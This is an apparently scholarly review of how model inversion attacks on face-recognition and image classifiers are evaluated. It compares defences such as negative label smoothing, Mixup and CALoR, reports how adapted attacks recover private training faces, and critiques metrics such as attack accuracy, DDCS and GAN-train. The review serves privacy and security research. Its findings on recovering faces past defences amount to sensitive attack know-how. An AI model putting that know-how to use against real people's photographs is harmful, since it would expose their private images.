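Several defences against adversarial examples looked strong until someone adapted the attack to them. Smith and colleagues argue that model inversion researchers have repeated this mistake by testing new defences with the same few attacks at their published settings. They changed the loss and step size in Plug & Play but kept the generator and target models fixed. One of their new losses still guides the search when the target model's confidence in its prediction is already close to 100%.

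The table shows attack accuracy under the standard attack and then under the best of the standard and changed versions:

| Data | Target model | Undefended | Negative label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | ResNet-152 | 82.3% → 96.9% | 10.5% → 69.2% |
| FaceScrub | DenseNet-169 | 89.0% → 97.8% | 20.8% → 83.9% |
| CelebA | ResNet-152 | 45.9% → 69.5% | 34.0% → 35.9% |
| CelebA | DenseNet-169 | 50.3% → 67.4% | 52.8% → 61.1% |

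More false positives under the standard judge don't fully explain the FaceScrub increase. For ResNet-152, the adversarially trained judge also accepted 47.6% of the images, up from 6.9%. The FaceNet distance to the private photographs fell from 1.22 to 0.80, which is about the distance for an undefended model under the standard attack. Similar changes to IF-GMI raised its accuracy against the same defended model from 8.7% to 53.2%.

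Struppek and colleagues had come close to finding this. They had tried larger steps and one of the same losses, but never together, and testing settings one at a time can miss an attack that needs both changes. In Smith and colleagues' test, combining larger steps with that loss reached 46.7% on the FaceScrub ResNet-152, and the other new loss brought the result to 69.2%.

The defence still has some effect on FaceScrub, since the changed attack gets 96.9% from an undefended ResNet-152. On CelebA, the defended ResNet-152 leaked 12 points less than the undefended one under the standard attack and 34 points less under the changed one. Negative smoothing may remove more information from this model, or these changes to the attack may work poorly against it. The DenseNet-169 results make the first explanation less plausible, because there the defended CelebA model leaked slightly more than the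 undefended one under the standard attack and only 6 points less under the changed one.

The changed attacks also raised attack accuracy against other defences, in 25 of 26 cases covering 13 ways of training a ResNet-152, each on two datasets. On FaceScrub, accuracy against Trap-MID, which plants a shortcut in the model to lead the attack away from real faces, rose from 40% to 87%. The exception was the FaceScrub model with anti-adversarial training, where accuracy stayed at 5.8%.

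Smith and colleagues didn't compute a knowledge extraction score. In these studies, the only such scores for negative smoothing under a modified Plug & Play attack come from Struppek and colleagues, who tested six changes one at a time. The score would probably rise with attack accuracy on FaceScrub, but nobody has trained the surrogate classifier needed to check.

### Two scores from one failed search

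Attack accuracy and the knowledge extraction score both depend on the attack. If its search fails, the reconstructions contain little information about the private faces, so both scores will be low no matter how much the model has retained.

When the two measures agree, a faulty evaluation classifier is a less likely explanation for low attack accuracy, because the surrogate doesn't depend on that classifier. But agreement can't rule out a weak attack. The 14.3% and 16.5% on FaceScrub both measured the same poor set of images, so they couldn't show that the private faces were unrecoverable, which researchers can test only by changing the attack.

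### Why the search stops early

In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism for the failure. (They are not the group that wrote *The Secret Revealer*.) An attack starts from generated faces of people who were not in the target model's training data. An ordinary model gives such faces low confidence, which rises only as the reconstruction gets closer to the targeted person. A negatively smoothed model already gives many of them nearly full confidence. The attack therefore quickly finds a face that gets nearly full confidence for class 17 without looking much like employee 17, the gradient shrinks, and the search stalls. Zhang and colleagues call the misplaced confidence "false certainty" and the stalled search "premature saturation".

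False certainty is the average probability that a model gives to its top answer for photographs of strangers. On FaceScrub, it was 0.42 for an undefended ResNet-152, 0.60 for BiDO, 0.88 for MIDRE, which erases random patches of the training photographs, and 0.90 for negative label smoothing. Eight versions of each defence, trained with different settings, had similar test accuracy. Within each defence, the versions that were more confident about strangers had lower attack accuracy, with correlations of −0.91 for negative label smoothing, −0.94 for MIDRE and −0.96 for BiDO.

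These correlations are strong, but each is based on eight models, and a stronger setting changes many things about a model besides its confidence. BiDO+, a later version of BiDO, trains on extra photographs of strangers to remove the false certainty. Average confidence on strangers fell from 0.60 to 0.22, but attack accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%. False certainty seems to explain little of BiDO's protection, even though this correlation was the highest of the three.

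A more direct test used temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant T before converting them into probabilities. Setting T above one makes the model less confident but doesn't change which class scores highest, so test accuracy stays the same. As T rose from 4 to 35, confidence on strangers fell from 0.90 to 0.37 and attack accuracy rose from 29% to 84%. (The paper's introduction gives the starting value as 24%.) Making an undefended model more confident lowered attack accuracy from 90% to 56%.

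The paper doesn't name the models behind these figures, but they match its results for DenseNet-121 on FaceScrub. There, the undefended model has an attack accuracy of 90%, and the negatively smoothed one has a test accuracy of 93% and an attack accuracy of 31%. The paper's main FaceScrub model, a ResNet-152, doesn't match because its undefended attack accuracy is 86%. The rise to 84% therefore probably applies to negative smoothing on DenseNet-121, rather than to all three defences.

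The temperature test leaves the mechanism uncertain. As Struppek and colleagues describe it, Plug & Play's default loss divides the raw scores by the sum of their absolute values, so dividing every score by T beforehand cancels out. Zhang and colleagues report using the default loss in their evaluations. If they also used it in this test, temperature could affect which starting faces and final images were selected, but not the gradients used in between. Better starting faces alone seem unlikely to explain the rise. When Struppek and colleagues let an undefended model choose the starting faces and then optimised them on a negatively smoothed one, attack accuracy was only 17%. Either the temperature test used a different loss, or something other than a vanishing gradient explains much of the rise.

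Whatever the explanation, the model's parameters were the same at 29% and at 84%. Anyone with a copy of the model can rescale its outputs, so the rescaling amounts to another changed attack. The result supports Smith and colleagues' finding on FaceScrub that negative smoothing had hidden much of the information instead of removing it.

False certainty also harms the operator. Suppose the high-security building sets a confidence threshold that admits 95% of genuine staff photographs. In Zhang and colleagues' test on strangers, such a threshold would wrongly accept 19% of them with an undefended model and 98% with a negatively smoothed one.

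### The conflict over Mixup

Zhang and colleagues recommend a different training method, Mixup, which doesn't make the model overconfident. It trains the model on blends of two photographs and their labels:

x̃ = λ x_i + (1 − λ) x_j and ỹ = λ y_i + (1 − λ) y_j

Mixup trains on blended images, and a blend of 70% employee 17 and 30% employee 204 gets a label with the same proportions. On FaceScrub with ResNet-152, Mixup cut attack accuracy from 86% to 11%, while test accuracy fell by less than 2 points. The model's confidence on strangers fell to 0.27. Positive label smoothing also trains on softened labels but gave no protection, so blending the images seems to matter.

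They compared Mixup with seven defences on two datasets, two architectures and two attacks. Mixup had the lowest attack accuracy in seven of the eight settings, though in one of those seven, on CelebA, it beat BiDO by 0.2 points, well within the variation between runs.

Smith and colleagues got a much less favourable result. When they changed the attack, its accuracy against a FaceScrub ResNet-152 trained with Mixup rose from 48.8% to 90.6%. On CelebA, it rose from 25.6% to 66.8%, close to the 69.5% for an undefended model.

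The two studies tested different strengths of Mixup. Both drew λ at random from a beta distribution with a single parameter that controls how even the blends are. Smith and colleagues set this parameter to 0.4, a typical setting for improving accuracy, which makes most blends look almost entirely like one of the two photographs. Zhang and colleagues set it to 2.5, which makes roughly even blends much more common. This probably explains a good part of the gap in the standard attack's accuracy against Mixup, which was 49% in one study and 11% in the other.

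Zhang and colleagues used only standard attacks, so their results don't settle whether the stronger version would hold up against a changed one. Their measurements give some reason for doubt. Mixup also made the attack's gradients smaller, and problems with gradients were part of what Smith and colleagues' changes overcame in other defences. Under very small adversarial pixel changes, Mixup lowered robust accuracy by 9 to 12 points, while anti-adversarial training lowered it by 71 to 95. Zhang and colleagues present this as protection with little loss of robustness. But if leakage rises with robustness, as Smith and colleagues argue, a model that keeps most of its robustness should still leak a lot to a better attack.

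Running the changed attack on a model with the stronger Mixup setting would resolve most of this. Neither study computed a knowledge extraction score for Mixup.

### CALoR and low-rank compression

CALoR, the defence that Yu and colleagues proposed, also did well on both measures. It combines three changes to the target model. The most important concerns the final layer, which converts a long list of features into one score per person. CALoR replaces its table of weights W with the product of two smaller tables:

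W = W_A W_B

W_A compresses the features to r numbers, and W_B computes the scores from those. For 530 people, Yu and colleagues used r = 32 or r = 50, which is enough to tell the people apart but leaves less room for other details of their faces.

Between the two tables, CALoR applies the tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. Large inputs all end up close to one of the limits, where the gradient is nearly zero. The third change is an additional round of training with the loss

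L = a p^b log p

where p is the model's probability for the right person and a and b are positive constants. This loss is lowest at p = e^(−1/b). With b = 8, as in the experiments, that is about 88%. The attack pushes for 100%, so it aims at a point where the private photographs no longer lie.

Yu and colleagues scored the defences with IF-GMI on their FaceScrub ResNet-152 targets, with either ImageNet or face pretraining:

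| Defence | Attack accuracy, ImageNet | Knowledge extraction score, ImageNet | Attack accuracy, faces | Knowledge extraction score, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | 72.7% | 99.2% | 91.8% |
| MID | 81.2% | 83.5% | 99.8% | 90.2% |
| BiDO | 79.2% | 72.8% | 98.4% | 91.6% |
| Negative label smoothing | 29.6% | 68.4% | 99.0% | 90.8% |
| TL-DMI | 64.6% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| CALoR | 28.2% | 41.8% | 60.8% | 62.0% |

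CALoR has the lowest value in every column, but with face pretraining the evaluation classifier still accepts three in five of its reconstructions.

The knowledge extraction scores aren't directly comparable with those of Struppek and colleagues. Yu and colleagues attacked only the first 100 people and made five reconstructions of each, so their surrogates presumably had fewer people to tell apart. The surrogates also had the same pretraining as the target models, so those in the face-pretrained columns may have started out good at recognising faces, perhaps including some of the celebrities in FaceScrub. For that reason, the ImageNet columns are the cleaner test.

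In those columns, the two measures no longer agree on negative label smoothing. It cuts attack accuracy by 56 points, almost as much as CALoR does, but the knowledge extraction score by only 4. The attack is different here and the smoothing factor is weaker (−0.02), and either could explain the change. Evidently, the agreement in the original study does not hold for this defence in general. The measures also disagree on MID, in the same way as in the original study.

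In Yu and colleagues' ablations of CALoR with face pretraining, compression alone lowered attack accuracy from 99% to 82%. Adding tanh lowered it to 65%, and the confidence loss lowered it another 4 points. So nearly half of the total reduction came from tanh, which was included to make gradients vanish. An attack can sometimes get around that kind of obstacle, as the negative smoothing results showed. Compression may be harder to overcome if it discards information about the faces, but its effect depended heavily on the rank. At r = 100, IF-GMI still reached 93% against the version without the confidence loss.

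Yu and colleagues tested CALoR against seven attacks, none of them adapted to it. Smith and colleagues didn't test it. Zhang and colleagues tested LoFT, a later low-rank defence from the same group, also using only standard attacks, and found attack accuracies between 20% and 36%. Like the first results for negative smoothing, CALoR's low scores on both measures therefore don't show how much a changed attack could recover.

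## Counting how many individual training images were recovered

An attack could score almost perfectly on both attack accuracy and the knowledge extraction score by producing varied, recognisable new pictures of each person, without copying a single private photograph. Li and colleagues, and Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *SoK*, use a stricter test: they match reconstructions to individual training photographs and count how many photographs have a match.

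### How repeated images mislead the usual scores

Li and colleagues give the example of a private set with five images. One attack returns copies of all five, and another returns copies of only one. Both attacks have 100% attack accuracy and a feature distance of zero.

FID differs between these two attacks, but it also gets worse when an attack returns duplicates. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, two attacks recover the same four photographs, and one of them also returns duplicates. FID is 18.3 without the duplicates and 27.5 with them, although both attackers obtain the same private information. Duplicates are common in practice because attacks usually optimise each face separately, and many of the searches produce nearly the same image.

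Li and colleagues also tested this with real photographs standing in for perfect reconstructions. Attack accuracy stayed close to 100% as they varied the number of photographs per person from 10 to 50. When they added up to 100 duplicates per person to a complete set, FID rose steadily, but only to about 2. Real attacks in the same paper have FIDs between 44 and 79 on faces, so duplicates probably explain little of those values. Duplicates could still change the ranking of two attacks whose FIDs differ by less than a point.

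### The Diversity and Distance Composite Score

Li and colleagues' alternative, the Diversity and Distance Composite Score (DDCS), averages over the private photographs instead of the reconstructions:

1. For each reconstruction, find the closest private photograph and record the distance under that photograph.
2. For each private photograph, take the average of the distances recorded under it. (A second version takes the smallest.)
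3. Turn each result into a score that is higher for smaller distances, give zero to photographs with nothing recorded, and average over the whole private set.

As a formula,

DDCS = (1/M) Σ s_i, where s_i = 1 / (d_i + c) if photograph i has a match and s_i = 0 if it has none

M is the number of private photographs, d_i is the distance from step 2, and c is a constant that keeps the score from becoming extremely large when a match is nearly perfect. The distance is LPIPS, which compares two images using the internal features of a pretrained network.

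Suppose there are five private photographs and c is zero. Attack A returns five faces that are all closest to the same photograph, each at a distance of 0.2. That photograph contributes 1/0.2 = 5 and the others contribute nothing, so the DDCS is 5/5 = 1. Attack B returns one face near each photograph, at a distance of 0.4. Every photograph contributes 1/0.4 = 2.5, so the DDCS is 2.5. Attack B scores higher on DDCS even though attack A's faces are closer, on average, to their nearest photograph.

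Exact duplicates leave DDCS unchanged, but a poor extra image can lower the averaged version. If an attack has produced a face at distance 0.2 from a photograph and then adds another at 0.6, the average distance rises to 0.4 and the photograph's contribution drops from 5 to 2.5, even though the attacker still has the good copy. The version that uses only the smallest distance doesn't have this problem.

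A more serious weakness is that a match doesn't have to be close, since even an image of pure noise has a nearest private photograph. The algorithm as Li and colleagues write it also searches the whole private set, so a reconstruction meant to show employee 17 can count as recovering a photograph of employee 204. An unmatched photograph may still have been exposed, because a good copy of two almost identical photographs counts as a match for only one of them.

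### Most photographs have no match

The private set for the main experiment was 50,981 photographs of 1,000 people from the face dataset UMDFaces. Li and colleagues compared Plug & Play with two attacks that also adjust the image generator. The first, HLoss, uses a term from Chen and colleagues' 2021 attack, which trains the generator to produce faces that the target model classifies confidently. HLoss mostly produced visual artefacts with a StyleGAN generator. The second, Li and colleagues' own attack, corrects the training step to keep the images realistic, then pools the results with faces from an ordinary generator.

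Some of the results are below. Coverage is the score that uses a ball around each private photograph, and DDCS is its averaged version. IR50-SE is a modified ResNet50.

| Target model | Attack | Attack accuracy | FID | Coverage | DDCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Plug & Play | 97.7% | 48.4 | 0.32 | 0.505 |
| VGG16 | Li and colleagues | 97.7% | 47.6 | 0.39 | 0.677 |
| ResNet50 | Plug & Play | 81.8% | 47.1 | 0.32 | 0.490 |
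| ResNet50 | Li and colleagues | 81.7% | 45.8 | 0.40 | 0.663 |
| IR50-SE | Plug & Play | 85.7% | 47.6 | 0.32 | 0.515 |
| AlexNet | HLoss | 16.7% | 62.1 | 0.15 | 0.390 |
| AlexNet | Plug & Play | 54.0% | 45.6 | 0.30 | 0.460 |

Li and colleagues report that most of the private photographs had no match, and that these tended to have more complex features than the matched ones. They give no overall percentage, but one can estimate it for VGG16. Their plot of matched photographs shows average distances of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, so each match adds about 2 to the sum if c is negligible. It must have been small, because with c = 1 a score of 0.677 would require nearly every photograph to have a match. By this estimate, Plug & Play leaves about three-quarters of the photographs unmatched, and Li and colleagues' attack leaves about two-thirds.

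On ResNet50, Plug & Play is very slightly ahead on attack accuracy but well behind on DDCS. The accuracy gap is too small to matter, so the two attacks are effectively tied on accuracy and only DDCS separates them. The ranking reverses more clearly in a test on dog breeds with a VGG16 target, where Plug & Play leads on attack accuracy (45.7% against 44.2%) but trails on DDCS (0.178 against 0.279).

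The choice of measure can also change which target model looks leakier. Under Plug & Play, attack accuracy is 12 points higher for VGG16 than for IR50-SE, but DDCS is slightly higher for IR50-SE.

The size of Li and colleagues' lead is hard to interpret, because their attack pools images from two generators. They show that DDCS rises as an attack returns more faces per person, but they don't report how many faces each attack returned in the main comparison. If the pooled set was larger, part of the lead came from returning more faces.

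DDCS also gives a lot of credit to poor images. With a ResNet50 trained on dog breeds, Plug & Play had 46 times the coverage of HLoss and nearly four times the attack accuracy, but its DDCS was only 10% higher. Li and colleagues didn't include a baseline of images generated without the target model, which would show how much of the score requires no information from that model.

### Ten attacks on training sets of different sizes

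Wen and colleagues report the number of matches separately from how close the reconstructions are to the private images. They also require an attack to return exactly as many images as the private set contains, because an attacker with no limit could generate every possible image and be credited with recovering the whole set. In one of their tests, raising the number of reconstructions from 5,000 to 40,000 matched many more private images but hardly changed the quality of the reconstructions.

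Their two sample-level numbers are

average distance = (1/N) Σ d(x_i, f(x_i)) and matched share = |f(R)| / M

R is the set of N reconstructions, f(x_i) is the private image closest to reconstruction x_i within the same class, and f(R) is the set of private images matched to at least one reconstruction. Wen and colleagues call the matched share "coverage", but unlike the ball-based score, it doesn't limit how far a reconstruction can be from its match.

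They use three measures for d, all of which compare images directly. Mean squared error is the average squared difference between pixels. PSNR puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, with higher values for closer images, so it always produces the same matches as mean squared error. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches, and equals 1 for identical images. They also use FID as a dataset-level measure.

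The experiments used ten attacks on CelebA, CIFAR-10 (small images of everyday things) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Two exploit updates to a model and try to recover 100 images used in the update. The other eight try to reconstruct the whole training set, which held 100 to 20,000 images (1,000 to 20,000 for CelebA). No attack reconstructed its target set exactly.

With a VGG16 trained on CelebA, six of those eight attacks had a better FID at 20,000 photographs than at 1,000, while the matched share fell for all eight. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 attack is the only one whose FID improved at every step:

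| Training photographs | Per person | FID | SSIM | Matched share, SSIM | PSNR | Matched share, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 116.7 | 0.101 | 100% | 9.14 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 103.4 | 0.116 | 66.8% | 9.72 | 60.9% |
| 5,000 | 5 | 94.9 | 0.135 | 50.5% | 10.09 | 43.7% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 94.0 | 0.150 | 44.1% | 10.45 | 37.2% |
| 15,000 | 15 | 93.8 | 0.157 | 40.5% | 10.62 | 33.7% |
| 20,000 | 20 | 93.0 | 0.162 | 38.3% | 10.73 | 32.2% |

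The experimental design produces much of the table's apparent trend toward better recovery of the overall distribution and worse recovery of individual photographs. When each person has one photograph and reconstructions are matched only to photographs of the same person, the matched share has to be 100%, whatever the reconstructions look like. The lowest possible share falls to 50% with two photographs per person and 5% with twenty. FID also tends to fall as the sample size grows, and PSNR tends to rise because the nearest of twenty photographs is usually closer to the reconstruction than a single photograph would be.

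The table still shows that the reconstructions cluster. If a person's twenty reconstructed faces were matched to twenty photographs at random, the expected share of photographs matched would be 1 − (1 − 1/20)^20, or 64%. The attack reaches 32%, so the twenty faces share about six nearest photographs. The matches aren't close either. The mean squared error of 0.088 at this size corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 30% of the brightness range, so hardly any of these faces can be copies of a photograph.

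Comparing different attacks at the same set size avoids the problems with growing sets. These are the results for 20,000 CelebA photographs:

| Attack | FID | Matched share, SSIM | Matched share, PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attack from 2015 | 336.9 | 54.8% | 10.1% |
| 2020 attack | 93.0 | 38.3% | 32.2% |
| 2021 attack | 97.7 | 18.9% | 15.4% |
| Pseudo-label-guided | 85.1 | 18.5% | 13.5% |

The pseudo-label-guided attack has the best FID but matches fewer than half as many photographs as the 2020 attack. On the other four architectures that Wen and colleagues tested with these attacks on CelebA, it also had the better FID but matched only 41% to 59% as many. In an extreme case, with a MobileNetV2 target on CIFAR-10, its 20,000 reconstructions had only about 18 distinct nearest training images. Its FID there was 232, slightly better than the 259 for a training set of 100 images.

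But an attack can have a high matched share even when it fails. The 2015 attack adjusts pixels without a generator, and its images barely resemble faces, with an average SSIM of 0.023. Yet by SSIM it matches more photographs than any other attack in the table, presumably because images unrelated to any photograph scatter more widely. This may also explain part of the 2020 attack's lead over the two later ones.

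The same problem can affect the evaluation of a defence. Differential privacy adds noise during training to limit each example's influence on the model. With this defence, the pseudo-label-guided attack's FID worsened from 85 to 120 and its PSNR fell from 11.5 to 10.4, but its matched share rose from 13.5% to 23.3%. An operator looking only at the matched share would conclude that differential privacy had exposed more photographs. A more useful count would include only matches within a fixed distance, chosen so that people agree the two images show the same photograph.

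### Memorisation

Wen and colleagues also wanted to know whether models that memorise their training data are easier to reconstruct from. They used a standard definition of memorisation for a training image x_i with label y_i:

mem(i) = Pr[f(x_i) = y_i after training with x_i] − Pr[f(x_i) = y_i after training without x_i]

Here f is the trained model. The score is high if the model classifies the image correctly only when that image was in its training set. For VGG16 on CelebA, the average score over 1,000 photographs fell from 1.00 with the smallest training set to 0.30 with the largest.

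For the attacks that use a generator, FID, SSIM and PSNR mostly improved as memorisation fell, the opposite of what Wen and colleagues expected. They suspected that the measures were unreliable, so they used GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, as the judge instead. They took 1,000 photographs that were in all six training sets. For each photograph, they gave GPT-4o a reconstruction from each of the six models and had it pick the one most like the original, repeating this five times. For the 2020 attack, the majority vote went to the model trained on 1,000 photographs for 349 of the originals, and to the model trained on 20,000 for 54. Results were similar for two other attacks, and when two other language models judged one of the attacks. Wen and colleagues conclude that memorisation is strongly correlated with successful reconstruction.

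The experiment can't separate memorisation from the number of photographs per person. In the smallest set, each person has one photograph, so leaving it out removes the person from the training data, and the memorisation score is bound to be close to 1. If an attack recovers the person's general appearance, that photograph is also the only one its output can resemble. Wen and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that these attacks work at the level of the class and are unlikely to recover one particular photograph among many.

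Results did not always worsen as the training set grew. The 2020 attack did slightly better against a model trained on 5,000 photographs than against one trained on 2,000. Against two transformer models, a newer kind of architecture, attacks did worse with the smallest training set than with several larger ones, and did best with 2,000 photographs for one model and 5,000 for the other. Wen and colleagues suggest that transformers need more data before they learn features of individual images.

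Pretraining also made a large difference. When a model was pretrained on other data before training on the private photographs, GPT-4o preferred the reconstructions from that model for at least 98% of the originals at every set size. So better general features help an attacker even when the size of the private set doesn't change. A cleaner test of memorisation would keep the number of photographs per person fixed and compare photographs with high and low scores within one model.

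Wen and colleagues found direct evidence that some attacks recover details of the training data. They added a black square to the corner of some training images and attacked the resulting model. The square appeared clearly in the reconstructions from the 2020 attack and one other. This shows that a detail shared by many training images can leak, but it doesn't show that an attack can recover a detail found in only one photograph.

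### The targeted photograph and other photographs of the same person

*DiffMI* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one that wrote *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*) uses a simpler way to separate a photograph from a person, which is to score each reconstruction against both. It studies a different kind of face recognition system, common in commercial use, that has no fixed list of classes. These systems store an embedding, a list of numbers computed from an enrolled photograph, and accept a new face if its embedding is similar enough. The attacker has a stolen embedding and tries to generate a face that matches it. The private image is therefore the enrolled photograph, not a training image.

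Type I accuracy is the share of reconstructions that a face recogniser matches to the targeted photograph. Type II accuracy is the share of matches when it compares the reconstructions with other photographs of the same person:

Type I: sim(F(x̂), F(x_target)) ≥ τ and Type II: sim(F(x̂), F(x_other)) ≥ τ

x̂ is the reconstruction, F computes the embedding, sim is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, and τ is the recogniser's threshold for accepting two faces as the same person.

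Across four target models and two datasets, Type I accuracy ranged from 90.3% to 99.95% and Type II accuracy from 74.5% to 94.7%. The gap was widest for FaceNet on LFW, a dataset of photographs of public figures, where Type I accuracy was 90.3% and Type II was 74.5%. Both figures are averages over four recognisers, including the one under attack, and excluding that one lowers them to 87% and 66%. Natural variation between photographs explains little of the gap, because real photographs of these people matched one another 98.6% of the time. The attack evidently recovered some details specific to the enrolled photograph, such as its pose or lighting.

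Even Type I accuracy doesn't measure how many photographs were copied, since a recogniser can accept a face whose background, hairstyle and expression differ from those in the original photograph. When ArcFace was the target, the attack had a Type I accuracy of 98.6% but the worst LPIPS and SSIM scores of the four attacks compared. Wang and colleagues say they aim to recover the identity rather than the pixels.

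Comparing reconstructions with photographs that the target model never saw would be valuable for ordinary classifiers too. If the reconstructions are as close to these as to the training photographs, the attack has recovered the person's appearance and not the training photographs. Neither Li and colleagues nor Wen and colleagues report this comparison for their sample-level scores, although Li and colleagues had 3,000 unused test photographs of the same people. Struppek and colleagues' surrogate classifiers did nearly as well on new photographs as on training ones, which suggests that much of what leaks is general appearance.

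### Whether it matters that a photograph was copied

Wang and colleagues argue that any image recognisable as the same person is a privacy breach, even if the details differ. Someone who wants to fool a face scanner or identify a stranger doesn't need a particular photograph. Ten participants judged their attack's reconstructions of LFW faces from a system designed to resist inversion. They said that the reconstruction and the target showed the same person 71.5% of the time, and picked the right person out of three candidates 80.5% of the time. By this argument, a model that reveals every employee's face breaches their privacy even if the matched share is low.

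Li and colleagues accept that a recognisable portrait is a serious leak, but reply that a particular image can reveal more than the typical image of its class, as with the patient's scan in their medical example. This reply is strongest when a person's appearance is already public. An attacker learns little from a portrait of a well-known politician, but could learn a great deal from a photograph of the same politician in a hospital bed.

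The experiments don't yet support the argument about medical images, because Li and colleagues tested faces and dog breeds. On dogs, the attack recovered some details of individual photographs, including the animal's posture and the general scene. But Li and colleagues explain their focus on faces by saying that single images in disease or dog-breed datasets contain limited private information, which is hard to reconcile with their argument that a patient's scan is what needs protecting.

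An average over the private set can also hide serious harm to a few people. Wen and colleagues don't count an attack as successful if it recovers only a few images accurately, but the leak is just as bad for the people in those images. Li and colleagues' distances for individual photographs are more useful here than their overall score because they show which photographs are most at risk. Li and colleagues suggest that the owner alter those photographs or remove them from training. That may not be enough. Wen and colleagues note that, in earlier research on memorisation, removing outliers didn't easily eliminate the vulnerability. The owner would have to retrain the model, attack it again and check whether other photographs had become the easiest to recover.

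## Other synthetic image sets that look right and train badly, or look wrong and train well

Reconstructed sets are hard to experiment on because nobody can set how varied or recognisable an attack's images are. Researchers who study other synthetic images have had more control. They have removed images from sets of real photographs, adjusted the variety of a generator's images with a single setting, and built training sets whose labels look wrong to any person. Their experiments produced sets that look right but train a classifier badly, and also the reverse.

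### GAN-train and GAN-test

Both ways of scoring reconstructions closely resemble scores from research on generative adversarial networks (GANs). In *How good is my GAN?*, Shmelkov, Schmid and Alahari (2018) proposed two scores for GANs that generate images of a requested class. GAN-test, which corresponds to attack accuracy, is the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images and tested on generated ones. GAN-train, like the knowledge extraction score, is the accuracy of a classifier trained on generated images and tested on real ones. Its test images are ones the generator never saw.

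They checked the scores on image sets whose contents they knew, made by removing or corrupting CIFAR-10 training images. First they added mild noise to all 50,000 images and compared this set with a random 5,000 of the same noisy images. GAN-test was 95% for both, since the remaining images were as easy to classify as before. GAN-train fell from 91% on the full set to 80% on the smaller one. FID changed only from 27.1 to 29.6, and a change that small could have come from either worse images or less variety.

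Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, had the opposite effect. As the share of replaced pixels rose from 1% to 20%, GAN-test fell from 82% to 15%, but GAN-train hardly changed. A classifier trained only on clean photographs can fail on noisy images, but it learns to ignore the noise when those images are its training data. People can usually recognise an object through that much noise, so the images probably still showed the right objects. Something similar may have happened with the strongest BiDO model on CelebA, whose reconstructions trained a useful surrogate although the evaluation classifier did not assign most of them to the target identity.

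Images from actual generators usually passed as their class better than they worked as training data for a classifier. WGAN-GP and SNGAN are GANs from 2017 and 2018, and PixelCNN++ generates an image one pixel at a time. The last column gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on real images.

| Dataset | Generator | GAN-test | GAN-train | Real training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SNGAN | 87.3% | 82.2% | 92.8% |
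| CIFAR-100 | SNGAN | 59.4% | 45.0% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | WGAN-GP, larger | 40.4% | 26.7% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | WGAN-GP, smaller | 4.3% | 5.4% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | PixelCNN++ | 27.5% | 4.8% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet | SNGAN | 39.5% | 9.3% | 59.1% |

The gap between the two scores is widest on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A classifier trained on real photographs put 39.5% of SNGAN's images in the intended class, but a classifier trained on those images got only 9.3% of real photographs right (the GAN-train score). FID couldn't replace either score. On CIFAR-100, SNGAN and the larger WGAN-GP had the same FID, 15.6, but their GAN-train scores were 18 points apart.

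Shmelkov and colleagues also asked five people to pick the more realistic of two CIFAR-100 images generated for the same class. They preferred SNGAN's image to the smaller WGAN-GP's in 274 of 500 comparisons, which was not a statistically significant preference, yet SNGAN's GAN-train score was eight times as high. Lack of variety can't be the main reason for that gap, because the smaller WGAN-GP also had a GAN-test score of only 4.3%. Its images apparently looked about as realistic as SNGAN's but seldom showed the requested class, much as a model inversion attack can produce a realistic photograph of someone other than the target.

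To measure variety more directly, they trained classifiers on increasing numbers of generated images. On CIFAR-10, GAN-train accuracy stopped improving at about 15,000 to 20,000 images from SNGAN, and at about 5,000 from an older GAN. Additional images mostly repeated what the classifier had already learned.

### The Classification Accuracy Score

Ravuri and Vinyals (2019), in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, ran the same kind of test on better generators. They replaced every photograph in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class, trained a ResNet-50 on the result, and measured its accuracy on real photographs, which they call the Classification Accuracy Score. They count at least four earlier groups who came up with this idea independently.

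The best-looking images came from BigGAN-deep, one of the strongest GANs at the time. Its truncation setting limits how extreme the generator's random inputs can be. A low setting keeps the generator close to its most typical output, which makes the images more realistic and more alike. The Inception Score in the table below is high when a classifier is confident about what each image shows and the whole set is spread across many classes. It doesn't measure variety within a class.

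| Training images | Inception Score | FID | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 332 | 2.5 | 73.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 339 | 20.8 | 5.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.5 | 316 | 14.4 | 15.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 215 | 7.4 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 109 | 11.8 | 42.7% |
| VQ-VAE-2 | 43 | 38.1 | 54.8% |

At the lowest truncation setting, the generated images had a higher Inception Score than real photographs, but a classifier trained on them was right only 5% of the time. Because only the generator's truncation changed between settings, this is strong evidence that a loss of variety can ruin a training set made of convincing images.

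A loss of variety may also partly explain why Struppek and colleagues got a higher knowledge extraction score when they left out the last selection step of Plug & Play. The effect is probably smaller with faces, since photographs of one person vary less than photographs of objects such as balloons.

An average over classes also hid total failures. Even at BigGAN-deep's best setting, the classifier trained on its images recognised none of the real photographs of balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners or spatulas. For six other classes, including red foxes and strawberries, it did slightly better than a classifier trained on real photographs. Similarly, a knowledge extraction score of 50% could mean that the surrogate recognises half the photographs of each person, or all the photographs of half the staff and none of the others, so a per-person breakdown would be useful.

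### Why realistic generators leave things out

Of the generators in the table, VQ-VAE-2 had by far the worst FID but trained the best classifier. At a lower resolution, a third model, HAM, also trained a better classifier than BigGAN-deep, with 54.1% accuracy against 40.6%, even though its FID was 46 and BigGAN-deep's was 4. VQ-VAE-2 and HAM learn by raising the probability they assign to the training photographs, or to compressed versions of them, so leaving out a whole kind of photograph increases their training loss.

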